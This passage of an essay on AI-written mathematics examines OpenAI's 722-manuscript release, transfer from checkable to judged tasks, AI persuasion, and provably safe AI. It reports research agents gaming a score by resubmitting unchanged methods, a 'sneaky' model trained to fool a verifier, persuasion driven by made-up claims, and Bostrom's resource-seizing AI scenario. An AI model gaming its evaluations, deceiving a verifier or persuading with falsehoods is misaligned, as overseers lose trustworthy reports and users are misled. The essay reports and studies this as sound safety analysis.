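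Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related game in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They then rewarded a larger model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. They retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

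Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time to read became better at judging the helpful solutions. Training for correctness alone had made solutions harder for people to check. However, the helpful model gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained solely for correct answers. The game also required an answer key, because the researchers had to know which solutions were wrong to reward the sneaky role. The game can therefore make solutions easier to read when their correctness can already be checked, but it doesn't provide a way to check correctness where none exists.

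### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is the largest test so far of AI proofs without a kernel. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough in 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

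About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others depend on the model's written argument and whatever checks OpenAI ran. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* quotes the company's warning that some of the unformalised results could have problems. An independent advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan the release but stressed that its involvement did not validate the results.

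OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts with the sign error on 7 October, a day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others clarified hypotheses, and one updated a citation.

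Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit did, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. A systematic audit would probably have caught most mistakes of the same kind, but many could remain if readers merely happened to notice this one.

As of 29 November, the number of withdrawals was still three. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. Alex Townsend of Cornell University also expected more errors and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

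The papers are slow to read. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. When Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose article Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* reprints, asked OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol about the papers, it described at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination. Until someone verifies or refutes that result, nobody can tell whether the model caught an error or rejected a correct proof.

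### What the correction record can support

Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%. If the 42% figure applies to manuscripts as well as to main results, about 420 manuscripts had no formal proof of their main result, and the three withdrawals are 0.7% of those. Counting all 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts gives 2.4% of the total, but that includes changes unrelated to whether a proof was right.

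These figures count only the errors that somebody found. They show that at least a few of the manuscripts contained invalid proofs, but they don't set an upper limit on how many did, because nobody has published how many of the unformalised papers an expert has read closely. Nobody reported further errors in the seven weeks after the first withdrawals, which could mean that few errors remain or that few people have finished reading.

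The lack of Lean code in the three withdrawn papers is also weak evidence of how much Lean protected the others, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake. Even if Lean gave no protection, a single error in a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 58% chance of being in one without a formalised main result.

By the earlier formula, the number of wrong proofs in the release depends heavily on OpenAI's unpublished filtering. Assume, for simplicity, that each of the 372 groups answers one problem, that the model offered a proof for all 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI published every proof that passed its checks. If those checks let through 0.1% of the wrong proofs, about 4 of the 372 groups would be wrong before any verification in Lean. At 1%, about 37 would be wrong, or a tenth of the release, and at 5%, about 190 would be wrong, more than half.

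In a smaller trial, the total number of problems was known. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. They found that models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also ran an internal model on all ten problems, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After consulting experts, it considered at least six of its proofs likely to be correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six.

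First Proof shows that only eight months before October's release, unformalised AI proofs could be wrong even when stated confidently, and that even experts could misjudge them at first. Its 80% error rate would be a bad estimate for the October release, because the October model was newer and OpenAI chose which results to publish, whereas First Proof counted every attempt.

A random audit could supply the missing figure. If experts refereed 100 randomly chosen unformalised papers and found fatal errors in five, the rate for the whole group would probably lie between about 2% and 11%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If OpenAI included the model's wrong proofs, outsiders could test how often a given grader accepts one. OpenAI could also record how many written proofs need repairs as it formalises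 more papers, though the papers it formalises first may be the easiest to get right.

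## Whether skill learned with a checker carries over to tasks without one

Better graders are one way to train AI on work outside formal mathematics. Developers would need them less if practice on checkable problems also made a model better at work that no program can check. People who expect this may have any of three claims in mind:

- Transfer: training on checkable tasks makes the same model better at other tasks. Testing this takes an experiment with copies of one model, only some of which get the training.
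- Common causes: scores on both kinds of task rise together because something else, such as a larger model or more pretraining data, improves both. Testing this takes scores for a series of models on both kinds of task, and evidence that practice in mathematics is not what raised the others.
- Early signs: progress in mathematics tells people in advance how AI will do elsewhere. Testing this takes dated forecasts that turn out better than forecasts made without the mathematics results.

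Each claim can be true without the others. If companies always trained models on mathematics a year before medicine, progress in mathematics would be an early sign of progress in medicine even if no skill transferred. Karpathy and Lee mainly doubt that skill transfers.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. All did well at mathematics, but many had not improved on other tasks or had got worse at them. Training method was a better predictor of improvement on other tasks than model size or architecture.

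To isolate the effect of the training method, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematics problems. One learned by supervised training to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

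| Tests | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false claims | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning in the second row, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

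Imitation more than halved the scores in the last row, while reinforcement learning raised them, probably because reinforcement learning changed the model less. When asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning differed from the base model in its word preferences on 14 tokens. The copy trained by imitation differed on 158, many of them words typical of problem solving, such as "Wait" and "Hmm".

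Huan and colleagues calculate a transfer index by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. In the last row, the copy trained by reinforcement learning gained 52% on other tasks and 176% in mathematics, so its index is about 29%. Most of that comes from CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5%.

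Later experiments give mixed results on how far the gains spread. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems into harder ones, and training on these also raised scores in subjects outside mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares training on mathematics, code, database queries and general questions, using guaranteed minimum scores rather than measured ones. Nine of the twelve pairings of a training subject with a different test subject improved on the base model. Mathematics was the best subject to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) similarly reports that training on other subjects interferes more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles.

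By contrast, *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that 100 steps of mathematics training raised accuracy by about 1.7 points on mathematics and lowered it by about 0.3 points elsewhere. The gap widened with further training, then levelled off. Differences in the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues' largest gains outside mathematics came on two tests where the base model scored only about 10%, which leaves room for easy improvements such as giving the answer in the expected form.

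*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains models to find counterexamples, which a program checks, and then tests them on ordinary mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model scored 83%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 88%, while imitation alone left it at 82%. The base model already formatted its answers correctly, so the gain came from better reasoning rather than better formatting, but it was small and still within mathematics.

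### From mathematics to open conversation

The tests in these experiments have right answers, so they show transfer from one checkable task to another. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also tested models on open-ended conversation. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. The reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with the correct one or from a reward model trained on human preferences.

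MATH500 is a set of competition problems. The two conversation benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's reply over another model's.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, imitation of solutions | 65.8% | 5.2% | 25.5% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
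| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training with the answer checker produced 45% of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. These are large shares for training that used only competition mathematics. But training on more checkable questions did not produce larger gains. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained from the same base model on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

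Conversation training, which never used a correct answer, raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did. Much of the gain may therefore come from applying reinforcement learning to an untuned model, whatever the subject. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a base model solved more problems just by having to begin its response with "Alright".

The effect of training order supports this reading. Training on mathematics helped a model that could barely hold a conversation, but did not clearly help one that already could. When Yin and colleagues trained a copy of the model on conversation first and mathematics second, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, though its Arena-Hard score stayed about the same.

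AI models judged all of these conversations. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the methods in the same order, and the pattern also held for a model with 8 billion parameters. Neither this study nor Huan and colleagues' used Lean. Both used programs that checked only the final answer, so their results cannot show what a model would learn from a kernel that checks every step. Casual conversation also differs greatly from planning a company's strategy or choosing a research question.

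### Progress on both kinds of task

Even if little skill transfers, common causes could raise scores both on tasks with a checker and on tasks without one. Scores have risen very fast on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, though the later figure is for a corrected set of problems.

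There is no equally long record for work that people judge. But three 2026 studies used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on different kinds of work, so the choice of model cannot explain differences between their results.

In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. The score was the geometric mean of the gains on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored 0. An ordinary average would have given it 53%.

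The agents reduced all ten failures, and their methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had one attempt each and could not revise it, while each AI result is the best of about 150. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance.

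Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested Claude on research with no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data in a table has changed in kind. Agents had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question, and the original authors reviewed the agents' papers. The papers got a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

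The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they lacked judgement about which results were worth having. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the researchers later found, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of looking for a better approach.

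Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign of a generator–verifier gap in AI research, which developers could use for training if AI reviewers are reliable. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. The formula for false acceptances also implies that reviewers would need to be very accurate if good papers are rare.

Both studies are about machine learning research, so the contrast between them suggests that having a score matters a great deal. But the studies also differ in other ways. A top conference sets a higher standard than somebody's first idea, and the reviewers of the two papers knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults. Chen and colleagues also left out alignment tasks that are hard to supervise,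 where *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even when no system is sabotaging the work.

The third study, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), shows that AI can still do poorly on tasks that programs can check. It tests AI on 108 office and professional tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several websites. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and almost 90% of the marks come from programmed checks. Claude completed 20.6% of the tasks, although it scored 83.5% on an earlier benchmark of much shorter ones. When it failed, it had typically forgotten a constraint or missed a message that arrived midway through the task. An attempt takes hundreds of steps, and people had to build the websites and write about 27 checks for each task, so practising on such tasks is far slower and more expensive than trying tactics in Lean.

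The measured result also depends on the scale. The same attempts completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the marks. Neither figure can be compared with a reviewer's score of 2 out of 6 or with the share of mathematics problems solved, so nobody can use these studies to calculate how far judged work lags behind mathematics.

### Persuasion

The strongest evidence against treating formal mathematics as an exception comes from persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions 8.3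 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

AI was also more persuasive when real money was at stake. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years increased the amount people gave from a £1 bonus by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while they took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since trained against it. Those debaters were among the best in the world, so a tie is still expert performance at a task that has no formal checker.

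Defenders of the exception view can reply that persuasion has a measurable outcome. Ratings taken before and after a 14-minute conversation are noisy, but a company could collect thousands of them and average out the noise. Persuasion therefore partly shares the five properties that make mathematics easy to train on, far more than a decision about a company's expansion does. But the researchers gave the models instructions and did not train them on these outcomes, so the models' skill must have come from their earlier training, perhaps partly from human ratings.

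However, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The number of factual claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This is a problem for any study in which people judge AI's work, because a model that became more persuasive without becoming more competent could still get better ratings.

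AI systems were once no more persuasive than ordinary people and lost to professional debaters, but they have since improved at both persuasion and mathematics. Common causes plausibly explain part of this progress. But these studies do not follow one series of models on both kinds of task, so they cannot separate common causes from transfer or from direct training on each task.

### What forecasters expected

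If progress in mathematics is an early sign of progress elsewhere, forecasts that missed in mathematics suggest that other forecasts could be wrong too. In the best-known miss, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. According to Understanding AI, prediction markets had also given low odds to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

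A single miss at 10% is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It favours someone who said 50% over someone who said 10% by a factor of five. The forecasters also had little history to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer points out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. One in 26 years is about 4% a year, so 10% was already above the historical rate.

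Other forecasts are harder to score. On the site Metaculus, the user isinlor (2020) asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and before the 2026 results 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. The question did not cover timing, and 38% was not far wrong. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. This question requires the AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so neither the Navier–Stokes result nor the Riemann proof settles it yet.

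There are few forecasts of AI performance on work that people judge, and the wrong ones include both overestimates and underestimates. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors to predict what the agents would achieve.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% chance (median) of a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept | Clear rejections of both papers |
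| 60% chance (median) of minor findings that interest the authors | The agents produced some |
| 9 of 11 expected errors the agents could not resolve | The agents resolved all but one, a bug in the software that ran them |
| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | The agents took them |

The coauthors were too pessimistic about engineering, where a program either runs or does not, as they had been about mathematics. If anything, they were too optimistic about the research, although two rejections are consistent with a forecast of 30%.

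Forecasting falls between tasks with a checker and tasks without one, because events eventually show who was right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and argues that this has now happened. The evidence consists largely of accounts from company founders, and those whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. In one account, a founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

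The timing also counts against a simple rule that mathematics comes first. Most of the persuasion conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up took place around late 2025. According to Understanding AI, a language model first resolved a somewhat famous open problem months later, in May 2026.

A fairer record would have the same forecasters make predictions on the same date for tasks with and without a checker. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) does something similar. In each of five categories, including mathematics, video and everyday logistics, it names an easier task that it gives AI an 80% chance of completing within the year and a harder one that it gives a 20% chance. If many people made such lists, AI should complete about 80% of the easier tasks and 20% of the harder ones in every category. A shortfall only in tasks without a checker would suggest that forecasters had relied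 too much on progress in mathematics.

### A study to separate the three claims

One project could test all three claims. It would start from a model that already follows instructions and converses well, so that gains could not come from simply learning to answer questions. The developer would give one copy of the model extra reinforcement learning on Lean proofs with kernel rewards, a second copy the same amount on open-ended requests with a reward model, and a third copy none. Repeating this several times with models of different sizes would show how much the results vary by chance.

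All copies would then do the same tasks, chosen because no program can check them, such as writing a research proposal, planning a small charity and advising a family on caring for an elderly parent. Experts would compare each answer with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and choose the better one. Scoring each task by the share of comparisons the model wins would put all the tasks on the same scale. Because persuasive writing can win such comparisons, the project should also record later outcomes where possible, such as whether a proposed experiment worked.

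For the next few years, each new general-purpose model would do the same tasks. Developers would disclose how much computing they used for pretraining and for training on mathematics, and whether they had trained the model on similar open-ended tasks with rubrics or learned graders. Before each release, two randomly chosen groups of forecasters would predict the new model's results on the tasks. Both groups would know earlier models' results, but only one would see the new model's mathematics scores.

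Suppose that, on tasks without a checker, a copy of a model without extra training wins 30% of comparisons and a copy trained on Lean wins 31%. A year later, a new model with more pretraining wins 45%, and its mathematics scores are higher too. Transfer would be too small to explain the gain. If the developer had not trained the new model directly on such tasks, the best explanation would be causes that improved both results, such as the extra pretraining. If forecasters who saw the mathematics scores had predicted 44% and those who did not had predicted 35%, the scores would also be a useful early sign, even though training on mathematics had barely helped. One release could be luck, so the two groups' forecasts would have to be compared over many releases.

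The main constraint is expert time. The study would need about 1,400 comparisons for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% at the usual significance level. The reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study took experts days, so most tasks would have to be ones an expert can judge in an hour or less. The study would therefore reveal least about long research projects, where the results so far are worst.

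## Whether proofs can make powerful AI safe

Experts would have less to judge if an AI system had to prove that its work was safe. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro say people should demand such proofs even from AI systems far more intelligent than humans. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Cheap, reliable hardware is enough to check the proofs, and the result does not depend on whether the system that wrote them is trying to deceive anyone.

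### The proposal and the "only path" argument

The plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Proof-carrying code comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips, drones and laboratory machines that run only this kind of code. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI systems would write the programs and the proofs. They compare this to medicine, where a company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug, but here the hardware would enforce the rules.

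Under the plan in *Provably safe systems*, AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. But Claude has already written a proof checker, the Lean kernel con-leche, though under close human supervision.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that their approach is probably the only way to keep control of AI at or above the human level. They rely on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI system may find it.

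This reasoning holds for a system that the axioms describe completely, but it concerns whether a proof exists, not whether anyone can find it. A gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, and proving a property might require checking them all. Engineers could therefore fail to find a proof even for a flawless machine. The axioms also describe only part of the world. If they leave out the possibility that a thief opens the machine's casing, a proof does not protect against it.

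### A DNA synthesiser that refuses dangerous orders

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, develop the idea into a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier ideally proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or otherwise puts an upper limit on the probability of failure.

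Both papers use the example of machines that make DNA to order, because someone with an AI-designed virus would need one to produce it. Such a machine builds a strand by adding one of the four bases A, C, G and T at a time. Its world model might state that a base can reach the strand only when the control chip opens a valve, and that attackers can send any order over the network but cannot open the casing. The specification could use a list D of forbidden sequences, each 50 bases long. For every strand s that the machine makes and every position i at which 50 bases remain,

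s[i] s[i + 1] … s[i + 49] is not in D.

The verifier checks a proof that the control software satisfies this requirement for every possible order. Tests cannot cover every order, because there are 4⁵⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, sequences of just 50 bases.

| Part | In the synthesiser | What a better prover adds |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The valves, the chip and what attackers can do | It can work out what follows from the model, but not whether real valves behave that way |
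| Specification | The list D | It can find contradictions, but not a dangerous sequence missing from D |
| Verifier | The check that the software never makes anything on D | It finds the proof that the verifier needs |

The machine will still make a dangerous sequence that nobody has put in D. Omohundro therefore prefers a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board, with the machine rejecting all others. This is safer, but the machine would also reject a harmless new sequence that the board has not yet approved. The real goal is for the product to harm nobody, and specifying that requires a world model that includes the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

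They also give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system is provably safe in the model for n steps, then it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per order, the guarantee for 10,000 orders is only

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The proof may be flawless, and a better prover would not raise this number. Only closer study of real machines could reduce ε.

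Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods for each part on a scale. For verifiers, informal testing is at level 1, a machine-checked proof at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read and check at level 10. A proof like the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be at level 9, which they consider sufficient. On their scale for specifications, which goes up to 7, the list D would be at level 3, because people wrote it by hand for one limited property. A level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in every context.

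The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where David Dalrymple was a programme director, committed £59 million to this approach in 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme planned to develop a formal language for world models and specifications, build AI systems whose work comes with proofs, and try them in areas such as energy networks. Energy networks suit the approach better than most settings because engineers already have mathematical models of them and can state limits such as a maximum load.

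### Proofs about an AI system's output

A proof could be about an AI system's output, ordinary software that it writes, or the neural network itself. For outputs, Omohundro proposes a gatekeeper, a trusted program between the AI system and the world. The AI system submits an action or a design with a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets it through only if the proof is valid, so nobody has to understand how the network works.

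But you can't tell from a valid proof how the system obtained it. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI turns the Solar System into computers to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, using even the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. If that AI found the same proof as Alpöge and Claude, the kernel would accept both, because the kernel has no information about what an author did to get a proof.

To prevent Bostrom's disaster, people would have to control the search as well as its result, for instance by limiting which computers the system can use. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure chips would do this by running an AI program only if it came with a proof that it obeys such limits. That proof would be about the program, so it would be much harder to find than a proof about a single output.

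As another precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a prover only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it act only by adding facts to a formal library. It would know little about the outside world and have few opportunities to seek power. The Riemann, Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs came from general-purpose models without these restrictions, so developers have the proving ability that the proposal needs, but not in this safer form.

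### Proofs about software

Tegmark and his coauthors use the term "vericoding" for an AI system writing a program from a formal specification and proving that the program satisfies it. The name contrasts with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever the model writes. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general-purpose models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. For most tasks, the models had five attempts, and they saw the error messages after each failure.

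| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus (for programs in Rust) | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an automatic solver, so the model only has to supply hints, such as a property that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the model has to write the tactics itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models were trained on far more Lean proofs about mathematics than about programs. Most solutions were under 100 lines. When the researchers read a sample of the successes, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

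These models are more than a year old, and proof has since become much less of an obstacle. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites results for OpenAI's o3 on Verina, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks. The model wrote correct code for 72.6% of them and a correct specification for 52.3%, but completed the proof for only 4.9%. By March 2026, *WybeCoder* (2026) reported that its system of AI agents raised the solve rate on Verina from 15% to 55% with small computing budgets.

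Larger programs are harder to prove correct. For *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) adapted 43 real software projects to Lean and wrote 2,705 specifications for them. AI agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. There were ten projects that no agent completed, even when Ye and colleagues supplied the code. Newer models may do better.

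An average project has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, an agent would complete about one project in 5,000 (0.873⁶³ ≈ 0.0002). GPT-5.5 completed 63% of the projects, so its failures must be concentrated in the hard ones. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a project typically depend on the same few missing invariants, which are properties that the program preserves as it runs. More attempts at each specification would not help much if the agent never finds those invariants.

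Agents also made some proofs easier by changing the program. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one. It could then prove all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 for the original code. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed. This is harmless here, but an AI system will tend to sacrifice any property that makes a proof harder and that the specification doesn't require.

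A "verified" program can also have very little proved about it. A verifier for programs checks postconditions, statements about what must be true when the program finishes. For a program that should return the largest number in a list, one postcondition might be that the result is at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Without any postcondition, the verifier checks only that the program stops and follows the language's rules.

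In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The method didn't require postconditions, so the mistake is to treat Dafny's acceptance as a sign that the programs are correct.

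The system built by Vempaty and colleagues requires every program to refer to a specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. They do not attribute every failure to a bad specification, since the tests or the translation could also be wrong. But a proof rules out violations of the specification for all inputs, so many of the failures probably came from specifications that did not capture what was intended.

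### What the zlib theorem guarantees

The theorem about the AI-written version of zlib, the file compression program, shows what a good specification can achieve and where its guarantee ends. For data smaller than about a gigabyte, it guarantees that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

De Moura described the code as proved correct "for every possible input", which is a slight overstatement because the proof only covers inputs within the size limit. The equation also leaves out several things that users expect. It does not limit how much time or memory the program takes, and on its own it does not show that the program can read files that other software has compressed.

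*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib. Its author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then told a Claude agent to look for faults. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many strange inputs to make it crash. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. This is impressive because memory errors have caused security holes in the original zlib for decades.

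The agent did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The code used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with a stated file size in the exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. It did this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, it therefore reserved

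(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 − 2⁶⁴ = 23 bytes,

and then tried to read the full amount into that space. The theorem about zlib was still valid, because it describes the program as a mathematical function and assumes that the runtime carries out that function correctly. A developer can fix the runtime or verify it too, but some layer of software or hardware will always remain that people have to trust on other grounds.

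### Proofs about neural networks

A proof about a neural network has to cover its outputs for a whole range of inputs. Here is a network with two units and a single input x between 0.4 and 0.6:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The goal is to prove that y is always below 0.3. The fastest method calculates the possible range at each stage. Both h₁ and h₂ are between 0 and 0.2, so y is between 0 and 0.4, which does not prove the claim. This range is too wide because the method does not use the fact that at least one of the two units is always 0. Treating x below 0.5 and x above 0.5 as separate cases proves the claim, since y is at most 0.2 in each. But every unit that can be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 300 such units can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

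In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues reduced the number of cases to check enough to verify networks with five inputs and 300 units, which advised aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that the network never gives the all-clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed.

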